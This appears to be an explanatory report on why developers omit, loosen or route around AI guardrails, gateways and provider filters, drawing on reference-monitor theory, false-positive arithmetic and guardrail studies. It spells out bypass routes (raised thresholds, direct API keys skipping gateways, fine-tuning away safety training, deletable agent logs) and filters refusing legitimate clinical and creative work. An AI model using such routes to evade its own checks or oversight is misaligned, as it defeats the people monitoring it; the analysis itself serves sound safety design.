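# Why developers bypass AI safety controls, and how platforms try to make the controls mandatory

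## Where safety controls sit in an AI application, and what makes one impossible to bypass

In software built on an artificial-intelligence model, a safety control is any mechanism that checks, limits or records the model's inputs, outputs or actions. The most familiar kind, the guardrail, screens text going into or coming out of a model, usually with fixed rules or a classifier (a model, often small, that sorts text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless"). Other controls limit how much money an AI system can spend, restrict it to certain files, or keep a log.

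Many companies that offer AI products rent the model from another firm and write their own software around it. They largely choose which safety controls that software contains, and some leave controls out, weaken them or switch them off. Firms further up the supply chain have responded by moving controls to places that the product's developers cannot change. Whether this works depends on where the control ends up and who can still alter it. Most of the reasoning used to judge this comes from work on shared mainframe computers in the 1970s.

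### The parties

The model provider trains a model and offers access to it. Other firms reach the model through a platform, which may be run by a cloud company or by the provider itself. The application developer, a person or a company, builds a product on the model. If the developer works in a larger organisation, an administrator there manages accounts, budgets and permissions. The end user is whoever types into the finished product.

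*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the moment of use, divides the roles a little differently because its subject is who might work against a control. It distinguishes the developer who trains the model (the provider, in the terms above), the deployer or integrator, the end user, and the fine-tuner, who retrains a finished model on further examples. One firm can fill several of these roles. A retailer that builds an assistant is an integrator, and if it then retrains the model on its old customer emails, it is also a fine-tuner.

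### One request and its route

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a customer-service assistant on its website. A customer writes that her table arrived with a cracked leg and that the driver threatened her when she complained. She quotes the driver word for word and asks for her £240 back. The assistant is an agent, which means its model can use other software, in this case to look up orders and issue refunds.

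Her message goes first to the retailer's own server, where the developer's code receives it. The code can then pass the text to a guardrail library, a ready-made package that checks it and returns a verdict. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) describes two components that developers use in this way. Llama Guard is a language model that classifies inputs and outputs for safety, and NeMo Guardrails lets developers script how a dialogue may proceed. These components run only when the application's code calls them.

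The developer's code also adds standing instructions for the model, such as to be polite and never promise a delivery date, but these are a weak control. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that Ge examined, the software pastes rules of conduct from a text file into the model's instructions at every call. Their enforcement depends entirely on how the model interprets the file.

The message may then pass from the retailer's server through a gateway, a server that the administrator places between the company's applications and the outside models. The gateway can attach the company's credentials, track the cost, keep a log and screen the text. It can do this for every application in the company, whichever team wrote it.

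After the message leaves the company, a filter on the platform's servers may screen it, and customers can adjust that filter's settings to some degree. The model provider may also run its own classifiers on incoming messages and on the model's replies. The remaining control is in the model itself, which the provider has trained to decline some requests and to handle others with care. This control consists of tendencies in the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, so it has no switch or settings page.

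The model writes an apology and proposes a refund of £240, and both go back along the route the message took. The model cannot issue the refund itself, so the application's code reads the proposal and sends a request to the retailer's payment system. Limits on tools apply at this step. The payment system might refuse any refund above £100 until an employee confirms it, or accept requests only for orders that belong to the logged-in customer.

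Ge argues that controls on text cannot prevent unauthorised actions, since these can follow from words that look harmless. Ge instead proposes four layers around the agent: a sandbox that isolates the agent's code as it runs; a second model that compares each risky action with the original task; narrow, short-lived permissions for each agent; and a log that software can add to but not delete from.

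### Five forms of bypass

A developer bypasses a control by omitting, weakening, disabling or avoiding it. Omitting it is the simplest way. The retailer's developers may launch without a guardrail library, or they may include one on the website but forget to include it months later in a phone app that reaches the model through new code.

Switching off a control reverses an earlier decision to include it. For example, a developer might disable it to track down a fault and then leave it off. Loosening the control's threshold is harder to spot. A classifier typically returns a score, and the application blocks a message when the score passes a set value. If the developer raises that value from 0.5 to 0.95, the control still checks and logs every message but blocks very little.

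A developer can also leave the control in place and route traffic around it, for instance by calling the provider directly with a personal key instead of going through the company's gateway. A developer can also avoid the protections in the original model's weights by fine-tuning the model or replacing it with one that has less safety training. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, although controls that a platform runs outside the model can persist.

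All five differ from an attack by an end user, even when they lead to the same bad output. An end user who tries to trick the assistant sends text through the intended route, so every control runs with the settings its owner chose, though it may return the wrong verdict. When a developer bypasses a control, it does not run, runs with other settings, or guards a model that is no longer in use. Better classifiers help against end-user attacks but do not stop developers from bypassing controls. Developers need no trickery to do this, and they usually mean no harm.

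Judging by Ansari's survey, the controls now on the market largely depend on the developer's cooperation. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the moment of use and found that fifteen are built on commercial technology already in production. But these are ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

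### The reference monitor

In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but no commercial system could keep them safely apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives an expert panel's reasons. Until then, security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine. The panel worried about a hostile user with a legitimate account who could write programs to alter or suspend the computer's protections. An application developer today is in much the same position, though without the hostility, because developers have legitimate accounts and write programs for a living.

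The panel's remedy was the reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the kinds of use allowed (reading, writing, executing) in the cells. In the retailer's grid, the cell in the assistant's row and the payment system's column might contain "refunds up to £100".

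*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) sets three requirements for the mechanism. It must be protected from tampering, it must run every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it meets the other two. Tampering includes changes made by hand as well as by a program, and the check has to cover the operating system itself. A control that a developer can turn off by unticking a box on a settings page fails this standard.

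The study's example of failure is the HIS 635, a mainframe of the period, with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not run every time. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, Anderson argues, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Teams hired to break in had also succeeded a number of times, which is evidence that the system was open to tampering.

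Exemptions caused the most trouble later. Anderson had allowed that some programs might need to run without the check, provided they counted as part of the security apparatus and were just as tamperproof and open to analysis. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) reports that when engineers built real systems this way, a great many functions needed exemptions, including printing, backup and parts of the network software, and it became unclear what "secure" meant for a program outside the policy that defined security.

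Ge suggests that an AI application in production might let low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the second model's check to save time. This is reasonable, but under Anderson's rule the code that sorts actions into low and high risk then becomes part of the control. Anyone who can edit that code can disable the check by classifying every action as low-risk.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and scepticism about designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An assistant that screens only the first message of a conversation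 uses such a design.

Thirty years later, engineers working on military systems had compressed all this into the acronym NEAT, which *Multiple independent levels of safety and security* (2005) expands as non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamperproof. These terms separate two ideas that Anderson had combined. "Non-bypassable" means that no other route leads around the check, and "always invoked" means that the check runs on every message along the intended route, not just the first. For AI applications, a broader sense of "non-bypassable" that also covers tampering is more useful. In this sense, a control is non-bypassable if it lies on every path from the application to the thing it protects and the application developer cannot alter it.

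### A property of a graph

That definition is easiest to apply by drawing the system. Boettcher and colleagues describe a secure design as a diagram of boxes and arrows in which information can flow only along the arrows. Their example is a device that takes messages from a private network, encrypts the contents and sends them over a public network, leaving the addresses readable so that the messages can be delivered. One box handles the private side and another handles the public side. An encryption unit and a small unit that passes on the addresses sit between them. Boettcher and colleagues call it crucial that no arrow runs directly from the private side to the public side.

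The missing arrow reduces how much of the system has to be examined. If a single program did the whole job, someone would have to check all of it, along with the operating system underneath, to be sure that no readable message could get out. With four separate boxes and fixed arrows, only the two small units in the middle and whatever holds the arrows in place have to be examined. The two large network programs can contain any code at all. Similarly, a platform with thousands of customers does not have to inspect an application whose only route to the model runs through the platform's own check.

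Stated generally, let *c* be the caller, *r* the resource and *k* the check. Then *k* is non-bypassable for *c* with respect to *r* if two conditions hold:

1. Every path along the arrows from *c* to *r* passes through *k*. Equivalently, if one deletes *k* from the drawing, no path from *c* to *r* remains. (In graph theory, *k* is then a vertex cut between the two.)
2. Nothing that *c* has the power to change alters *k* or its settings, or opens a path from *c* to *r* that avoids *k*.

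The second condition covers indirect as well as direct control. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, can change the list of people who have access, can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, a developer who cannot edit the gateway's settings directly but can add people to the group of gateway administrators still has the power to edit them.

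The five forms of bypass map onto these conditions. The first condition is false when a developer leaves out a control or routes traffic around it. A developer can switch a control off or loosen its threshold only if the second is false. Changing the model replaces *r* with another resource, so the graph must be redrawn to see whether any check guards the new one.

The drawing should include credentials as arrows. An API key is a secret string that a service accepts as proof of who is calling, so it appears as an arrow from whoever holds it to that service. If only the gateway holds a key to the model, deleting the gateway cuts off the retailer's developers. If one of them also has a key that the provider accepts directly, that developer can skip the gateway, however strict its settings. Some arrows never get drawn. Boettcher and colleagues mention hardware devices that could read and write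 memory without passing through the processor's memory protection. A forgotten test account or an old version of an interface could provide a similar way around the controls in an AI application.

Whether a control meets the definition also depends on the caller and the resource, which people easily forget when they call a control mandatory. The gateway may be impossible for the retailer's developers to bypass but optional for its administrator. The provider's classifiers may lie on every path to the model, but they don't protect the payment system, because the application sends the refund request itself and could send one without consulting the model. Only a check at the payment system, or immediately in front of it, protects the retailer's money.

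Whether a control can be bypassed also depends on what the caller can do with the resource. Anderson thought that even the insecure machines of 1972 could support a reasonably safe database service if users could only submit queries, but not if they could write general programs. A developer who reaches a model only through a provider's interface is like the user limited to queries, while a developer with a copy of the weights has full control of the model.

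### Six questions for judging a control

A complete drawing is hard to get in practice, but the answers to six questions provide most of what it would contain: where the control runs, who holds the credentials, who can edit the settings, what other paths exist, what happens when the control fails, and who sees that it was off. The table gives typical answers for a library in the application, a gateway inside the company, and a filter on the provider's side, though a particular product may differ.

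| | Library in the application | Gateway | Provider-side filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it run? | Inside the application, on the developer's servers | On a server under the company's administrator | On the provider's servers, next to the model |
| Who holds the credentials? | The developer | The gateway alone, in a careful set-up; otherwise developers too | The developer has a key, but it opens only the filtered route |
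| Who can edit the settings? | The developer | The administrator | The provider, and customers within the range it allows |
| What other paths exist? | Any call to the model that omits the library | Any key or network route that reaches the model directly | None to that model through that provider, unless it keeps an unfiltered route; other models remain |
| What happens when it fails? | Whatever the developer wrote; if the code ignores the error, requests go through | Requests stop, unless the application has a fallback route | The provider decides, and the developer may not know which way |
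| Who sees that it was off? | The developer, if anyone | The administrator, though direct calls leave no trace in the gateway's log | The provider, and customers only if it tells them |

The question about credentials covers identity as well as access. Anderson assumed that users would be identified outside the reference monitor, and that assumption is easy to break. If the customer-service assistant and an intern's experiment share a key, an upstream filter can't apply a stricter rule to one than to the other.

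A control fails open if requests pass unscreened while it is down, and fails closed if the system refuses them. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that access depend on explicit permission, because a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse legitimate requests when it breaks, and somebody soon complains. A mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let everything through when it breaks, and normal use may never reveal the fault. Most guardrails work by exclusion, since they pass any text the classifier does not object to. An assistant whose guardrail has stopped working therefore appears to the retailer and its customers to be working well.

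It therefore matters who can see that the control was off. Saltzer and Schroeder doubt that a reliable record of breaches can replace prevention, because a clever intruder can undo both the damage and the record of it. OpenClaw has this weakness. Ge examined its source code as it stood in March 2026 and found that it keeps its logs in an ordinary directory, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. OpenClaw's sandbox is also optional and off by default, so a user who never turns it on may be running the agent with neither a sandbox nor a reliable record of what it did.

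The library does poorly in the table only as a mandatory control. Its advantage is that it runs closest to the developer's code, which has access to facts such as that the customer ordered a table and that it was delivered on Tuesday. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred libraries to shared system code where a designer had the choice, because users who distrust a library can substitute another "or not use it at all". They wanted to protect users from errors in code that everyone has to share. A platform that wants every customer to run the same check has to remove the freedom to replace or skip it, which again exposes customers to errors in shared code.

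### A control that always runs can still be wrong

The two conditions on the graph concern whether a check runs, not whether its verdict is correct. The method of Boettcher and colleagues therefore requires separate evidence that each trusted component does its own job and that the components, joined only by those arrows, form a secure system. For example, the diagram of the encryption device can establish that every message goes through the encryption unit, but not that the unit encrypts it.

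Anderson's monitor had an easier task than a guardrail because it only had to check whether an entry was in a list, while a guardrail has to classify meaning. Ge concedes that nobody can list in advance every action that a task described in ordinary language permits, so the second model only approximates such a list. In Ge's tests, the best-balanced of the locally run judges stopped about 98 per cent of malicious actions but also blocked roughly 10 to 20 per cent of harmless ones (false positives).

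AI guardrails also fall short of the original standard here, and it is hard to see how they could meet it at present. Anderson considered a few hundred thousand instructions too many to verify, and the judges that Ge ran locally have between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Parameters are not instructions, but nobody can inspect billions of either one by one. Even if a platform makes such a guardrail tamperproof and runs it on every request, the guardrail will still not be evaluatable in the acronym's sense. Hiring attackers to test it does not solve this because, as Anderson pointed out, when a team of them fails to get in, the system's security is still unknown. The £100 limit on refunds, by contrast, only compares two numbers, and a programmer can check all of it in an afternoon.

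A control's accuracy is thus separate from how hard it is to bypass. Developers can leave an accurate library out of the next release, while nobody downstream can correct an unavoidable control that is often wrong. The customer with the cracked table quoted the driver's threats word for word, and a classifier may well score her message as a threat. If the classifier runs in a library, the retailer's developers can find the error in their logs and make an exception for complaints that quote someone else. If it runs in a filter they cannot adjust, the filter will block her message again when she retries, and it may also block similar complaints to any other shop that uses it.

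## Why application developers leave controls out or switch them off

Nearly everyone who writes to a furniture shop means no harm, including the customer with the cracked table. When harmful requests are this rare, even a fairly accurate guardrail blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones, and the developer has to deal with the people it turned away. Guardrails also slow an application down, cost money, refuse requests without a usable explanation, and need someone to install and maintain them. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks well and others hardly at all.

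### Why most blocks are wrong

Suppose the retailer's assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If the guardrail blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it makes 90 correct blocks and 1,998 wrong ones, so only about 4 per cent of its blocks are correct.

In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the guardrail catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The share of blocks that are right is

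*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching every harmful request would add ten correct blocks a day, but fewer than 5 per cent of all blocks would be right. Lowering *f* from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent instead would cut wrong blocks to about 100 a day, and about 47 per cent of all blocks would be right.

Many applications run more than one check. A retailer might screen the customer's message, the order record that its assistant looks up, the proposed refund, and the reply, then screen the reply again for personal data. If each check wrongly stops 2 per cent of harmless requests, and the errors are independent, a harmless request passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the application blocks about 9.6 per cent of harmless requests.

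| | Harmful requests blocked per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 2% wrongly blocked | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| One check, 0.1% wrongly blocked | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Five checks, 2% each | nearly 100 | 9,598 | 1.0% |
| Five checks, 0.1% each | nearly 100 | 499 | 17% |

At 2 per cent, four extra checks catch about ten more harmful requests a day and wrongly block 7,600 more harmless ones. Real checks are not independent, since a message that quotes a threat may well trip several at once. The true numbers of wrong blocks and extra catches would therefore both be lower than the table gives.

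*StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour, contains the same sort of calculation. In its test set, 8.1 per cent of cases were rogue. A language-model monitor caught 95.4 per cent of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6 per cent of the harmless ones, so 60 per cent of its alerts were correct. A monitor that matched fixed patterns flagged 78 per cent of the harmless cases, and only 9 per cent of its alerts were correct. But 8.1 per cent would be a very high rate for a shop. If 1 case in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2 per cent of the language-model monitor's alerts would be correct.

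A developer who opens the log of blocked messages therefore finds pages of messages from ordinary customers. Security staff have had the same problem for years. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's network for intrusions. Analysts there spend much of their time checking false alarms, which makes them more likely to overlook a real attack. People who have to approve each step a coding agent takes become fatigued in a similar way.

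### How often guardrails block harmless text

A false-positive rate of 2 per cent is realistic for some guardrails. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8 per cent. Other published rates range from zero to more than 50 per cent, and much of the variation comes from the kind of text the researchers chose to test.

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* The team turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting and sent each platform the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The filters on incoming text wrongly blocked 1 prompt on one platform, 6 on another and 131 on the third. Of those 131 prompts, 95 were maths questions and 25 asked for a review of computer code, so a tutoring company would have been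 affected far more than a shop using the same product. Developers with more relaxed settings would probably have seen fewer wrong blocks. The team finished testing before 10 March 2025, and the figures are too old to be a good guide to any of the three platforms today.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who sell no guardrails themselves, tested 33 of them from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. Their test of incoming text used 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained as a guardrail, stopped the largest share of harmful prompts, 94.9 per cent, and none of the harmless ones.

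That result is much better than most of the 2025 figures, but the test used few harmless prompts, and they were easy because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 harmless prompt in 200 would have about a one-in-five chance of getting through 300 without a mistake. At the retailer, such a filter would make about 500 wrong blocks a day and 95 correct ones.

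Everyday traffic seems to be harder for guardrails. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of a new guard model intercepted, on average, between 3.69 and 5.05 per cent of harmless text queries from real use, and that two Qwen3Guard models intercepted more. A developer who chose a guardrail for its clean score on 300 prompts could easily be surprised by how many harmless queries it intercepts in the first week.

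How often a guardrail blocks harmless work also depends on the subject. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) describes guardrails for groups of AI agents that debate a problem before answering. A general-purpose language model acting as a judge blocked between 17 and 54 per cent of harmless work, depending on the set of tasks. On one set of programming problems, its wrong blocks cut the group's accuracy by 24 percentage points. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing on any of these tasks, so the same family of models looks faultless on exam questions but performs rather poorly on real conversations.

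One wrong block can make an agent fail a whole task. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that controls a robot completed 61.9 per cent of safe tasks with no guardrail. It completed 59.2 per cent when Llama Guard checked what the robot perceived, and only 45.2 per cent when another guardrail, EMBGuard, checked the robot's written plans. The last figure was so low because EMBGuard wrongly flagged more than a quarter of safe cases.

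Some of these errors occur because a guard model misreads a word or subject. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that its own model reacted to words such as "charge", "punish" and "burn it down" when people used them figuratively or innocently, and sometimes treated a mention of a sensitive subject as approval of it. But a fair number of its supposed false positives were prompts that arguably should have been blocked, such as questions about lethal methods, which the test's labellers had marked as safe. Published false-positive rates can therefore be too high as well as too low.

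### Delay and fees

A check on the customer's message delays the model's answer unless the two run at the same time. A check on the finished reply causes a more noticeable delay, because the application can't show the text as the model writes it. The retailer's customer will hardly notice a fifth of a second. But if an agent takes twenty steps and the application checks each one, checks of a fifth of a second add four seconds in total, and one-second checks add twenty.

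*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) used harmless and harmful prompts to measure the accuracy and delay of open-source guardrails, commercial filtering services and general language models instructed to act as moderators. The authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the services they tested. They reported accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a guardrail blocks harmless text or misses harmful text. The table gives the range of F1 scores for each type on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the average delay.

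| Type of guardrail | F1 score on harmless prompts that look harmful | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source guardrails | 0.82–0.97 | 0.04–3.7 |
| Commercial filtering services | 0.90–1.00 | 0.05–0.36 |
| General language models as moderators | 0.82–0.98 | 0.42–8.9 |

These scores overstate how well the guardrails work. If every prompt in a set is harmless, an F1 score of 0.94 means that the guardrail blocked about 11 per cent of them. A filter can also get a perfect score because it blocks very little, harmful or not. Microsoft's service scored 1.00 here but missed most of the harmful prompts in several other tests.

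When Kumar and colleagues told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step before giving its verdict, it became slower and wrongly blocked more harmless prompts. Its average time rose from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds, and its score on PHTest, which tests for such wrong blocks, fell from 0.96 to 0.82. Mistral Large's average time rose from 1.3 to 8.9 seconds, and its score fell from 0.95 to 0.83. The reasoning usually helped these models catch more harmful prompts, but for a developer with impatient and mostly harmless customers, the delays and wrong blocks would have mattered more.

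Newer systems have improved on these numbers. Waibl and colleagues found that purpose-built guardrails now catch clearly harmful text as well as the best general models do, with about a fifth of the delay. The table shows four of the strongest systems, with prices scaled to the retailer's 100,000 messages a day.

| Guardrail | Text it checked | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Seconds per prompt | Cost of 100,000 prompts |
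|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Incoming | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $12.90 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open weights) | Incoming | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $6.40 |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | Incoming | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $2.90 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Replies | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $95.00 |

Kumar and colleagues' claim that safety always reduces speed or usability therefore looks weaker for ordinary content than it did in 2025. It holds up better for odd-looking text. When Waibl and colleagues wrote harmless requests in the style of known tricks, the typical purpose-built detector flagged half of them, and the typical general model flagged 14 per cent.

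Fees are a weak reason to drop most of the guardrails in the table. Qwen3Guard's cost falls to about 40 cents a day if the retailer runs it on its own hardware and processes messages in batches. Ministral costs $10 a day less than Qwen3Guard does without batching, but it would wrongly block about 1,700 more customers if these error rates held for the retailer. Fees are a stronger reason to drop GPT-5.2, which costs $95 a day, or nearly $35,000 a year. Guardrails would also cost more than these figures for agents that read long documents, because the price rises with the length of the text.

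### Refusals that nobody explains

Developers can't fix a wrong block until they know what caused it. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests how well AI tools help people design interactive stories, reports this problem with filters at two large providers. OpenAI's image model GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and refused them again on several retries. Other refusals went away when the researchers repeated or reworded the prompt.

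That inconsistency hurts a product. If the shop's assistant refuses a message today and answers the same message tomorrow, the developers can't reproduce the fault or tell the customer what to change. The label on the story prompts didn't help either, because it named an unrelated category.

The trouble is worse for developers whose software handles sensitive text. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) describes software that writes up clinical notes for psychologists and psychiatrists. Microsoft's self-harm filter kept blocking phrases that clinicians have to record, such as "no self-injury intentions". Müller had already relaxed the filters as far as Microsoft allowed and asked for an exemption. Support staff told him they had forwarded the request, but nothing changed, and he warned that his company would have to switch providers.

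A Microsoft moderator replied that the filters were deliberately conservative about self-harm and could not distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. Microsoft grants narrow exceptions to clinical services that document their safeguards. In the meantime, the moderator suggested having a clinician review each transcript before any of it reached the model. That would have been safe, but clinicians would have had to do some of the work the product was meant to spare them.

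Another forum user, nonplasmic (2025), in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, called Microsoft's filters "too strict" and had applied to remove them completely. Microsoft rejected the application. A forum volunteer suggested applying again with more detail, or running a model on the developer's own premises for more control. The developer did not say in the post what they were building, so readers can't judge whether the filters were too strict for it.

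These two posts are anecdotes, and because people post on support forums when something has gone wrong, they can't show how many developers have the problem. Firms that use language models to sort abusive posts ought to have it too, because they send the model abusive text, but comparable public complaints from them are hard to find.

Some measurements make Müller's complaint plausible. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) attached a research filter to each of six open models and tested it on harmless questions from several professions. Depending on the model, the filter wrongly flagged between 3.1 and 13.7 per cent of 1,000 health questions and between 0.4 and 6.3 per cent of 1,063 legal ones. Results varied most for cybersecurity questions, with no errors on three of the models and 12 per cent on another. A developer could get a very different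 error rate just by changing the model used with the filter.

### Installation, and settings that stay loose

Adding a guardrail library takes one line of code in the tutorial but more work in a real product. The retailer's developers have to decide which text to send to the guardrail, what to tell a customer whose message it blocks, and whether to let messages through when the guardrail is down. They also have to test it in each language the shop sells in.

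The tools themselves add to the work. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), moderation services such as OpenAI's and Microsoft's often fail to separate risks posed by the user from those posed by the model, and they offer little room to adapt their policies to a particular application. *AprielGuard* also says that developers who need to cover different kinds of risk may have to run separate guard models, some of which have licences that restrict commercial use. *Fence* (2026) argues that the filters built into commercial models are only a foundation and that each application needs specialised guardrails on top. This is probably right for a bank or a clinic, but it means a developer who already has one guardrail must build and maintain another.

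Developers can try to get round this by writing a paragraph of instructions that turns a general language model into a guardrail, but Waibl and colleagues found that the best wording differs from model to model. GPT-5.2 judged 94 per cent of their test prompts correctly with a very short instruction and 86 per cent with a longer one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer instruction, judging 85 per cent correctly, compared with 75 per cent with the short one. A team that changes models but keeps its old instructions can therefore weaken its guardrail without meaning to.

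Developers also loosen settings for a good reason and then forget to tighten them. Suppose one of the retailer's developers is testing refunds, and the filter keeps blocking her test messages because they contain made-up threats from drivers. She raises the filter's threshold and gets the refunds working. The shop then copies all the test settings to the live website, including the raised threshold, and the site still appears to work normally.

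If developers relax a guardrail for testing and forget to restore it, the setting is likely to last, because people outside the team seldom report a filter that lets too much through. No published study seems to have counted how often this happens.

### Whose losses count

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on what the control prevents and on who would otherwise have suffered. Let *n* be the number of harmful incidents that a control prevents in a day, *L* the developer's average loss from one incident, and *C* the daily cost of the control to the developer. A developer who looks only at the firm's own accounts keeps the control if

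*nL* > *C*.

Incidents also hurt other people. If *E* is the average loss to everyone except the developer, the public interest favours the control when

*n*(*L* + *E*) > *C*.

The two tests give different results when *C* is between *nL* and *n*(*L* + *E*). In that range, the developer saves money by switching off a control that other people would want to keep.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily this happens. The guardrail described earlier wrongly blocks 1,998 requests a day. Suppose each wrong block costs the retailer 20p on average, since most customers rephrase or telephone and a few give up. That comes to about £400 a day, and fees and upkeep add £50, so *C* is £450. If 1 in 100 of the 90 harmful requests it catches each day would otherwise have led to an incident, *n* is 0.9. If each incident costs the retailer £300 and other people £700, the guardrail saves the retailer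 £270 a day but costs it £450, so the retailer is better off without it. Counting everyone's losses, the guardrail prevents £900 of harm a day for the same £450.

A more accurate guardrail removes the conflict, so reducing wrong blocks can partly replace a rule that makes guardrails mandatory. If the guardrail wrongly blocks only 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, those blocks cost the retailer about £20 a day, and *C* falls to £70. The retailer then gains £200 a day by keeping the guardrail, so nobody has to force it to.

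The second inequality still leaves something out, because blocked customers are members of the public too. Suppose each of them loses 30p worth of time and patience. That adds about £600 a day to the cost, for a total of £1,050, which is more than the £900 of harm that the guardrail prevents. Writing *B* for the losses of people whom the control wrongly blocks, the full public test is

*n*(*L* + *E*) > *C* + *B*.

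With these numbers, the retailer would be right, from everyone's point of view, to switch the guardrail off. A platform that made it compulsory would make things worse.

The result therefore depends heavily on *n*, which should count only the incidents that nothing else would have stopped. Unit 42 noticed that filters on replies rarely had anything to block, often because the model had already declined the harmful request. If the model's own training would have prevented eight of every nine incidents in the example, *n* drops to 0.1 and the guardrail prevents only £100 of harm a day. The model's own refusals can therefore be a sound reason for leaving a guardrail out.

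It can also be a guess, because developers see wrong blocks in their logs and inbox every day but don't see the incidents that a guardrail prevented. Serious incidents may be so rare that a small firm decides it doesn't need protection before it has seen one. A small firm also cannot lose more than it owns, however much harm its product does, so *L* stays low in the very cases where *E* is largest.

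### What developers say about their reasons

The inequality describes what a developer has reason to do, but developers may be thinking about other things. There seems to be no good study of why people who build on language models leave guardrails out or turn them off.

The nearest large body of evidence is about responsible AI in general, which includes fairness, privacy, explainability and other concerns as well as safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that firms often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe short deadlines, small budgets, and resistance from managers when the work would cost money or delay a launch. More than 120 studies also find that even people whose job includes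 this work often lack the expertise for it.

That fits the idea that developers weigh a drawback they can see against a loss that may fall on someone else, or never weigh the two at all. But skipping a fairness audit is not quite the same as raising a threshold to stop a large number of complaints. The evidence also consists largely of what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, only three used contextual inquiry (a structured way of watching people at work), and two ran controlled experiments. Someone who turned off a filter to meet a deadline may not remember it a year later, or may prefer not to mention it.

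Some smaller studies cover generative AI, but not why developers leave controls out or switch them off. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports interviews with product managers about responsible use of generative AI, including the business benefits and personal incentives they saw in it. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people in security operations centres between January 2025 and April 2026. Their interviewees worried about relying too much on language models but were keen to adopt them anyway, and said that competition left them little choice. However, security professionals presumably think about risk more than most people, and the interviews were about adopting a tool rather than removing its guardrails.

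Platforms could answer part of the question from their own records. When a customer loosens a filter that runs on the platform's servers, the platform can log the change, the date and whether the customer reversed it. If the guardrail is inside an application, only the developer would have such a record. Neither record would show why the developer made the change.

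## Approval prompts in coding agents: how often they are skipped, and what replaced them

Such records exist for one control, the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic has published figures on how often developers approve, silence or switch off these prompts. A coding agent uses a language model to write software and run commands on the developer's own computer, and a permission prompt asks the developer to approve one of those actions before it happens. The prompts protect the developer as well as other people, so developers ought to be more willing to keep them than a guardrail that protects only strangers.

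### How a prompt works, and how it disappears

Suppose one of the furniture retailer's developers asks Claude Code to fix the refund page. The agent reads some files, changes a few lines and proposes a command that installs a package. It then shows her the command and waits for a yes or no. In manual mode, Claude Code pauses like this before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*.

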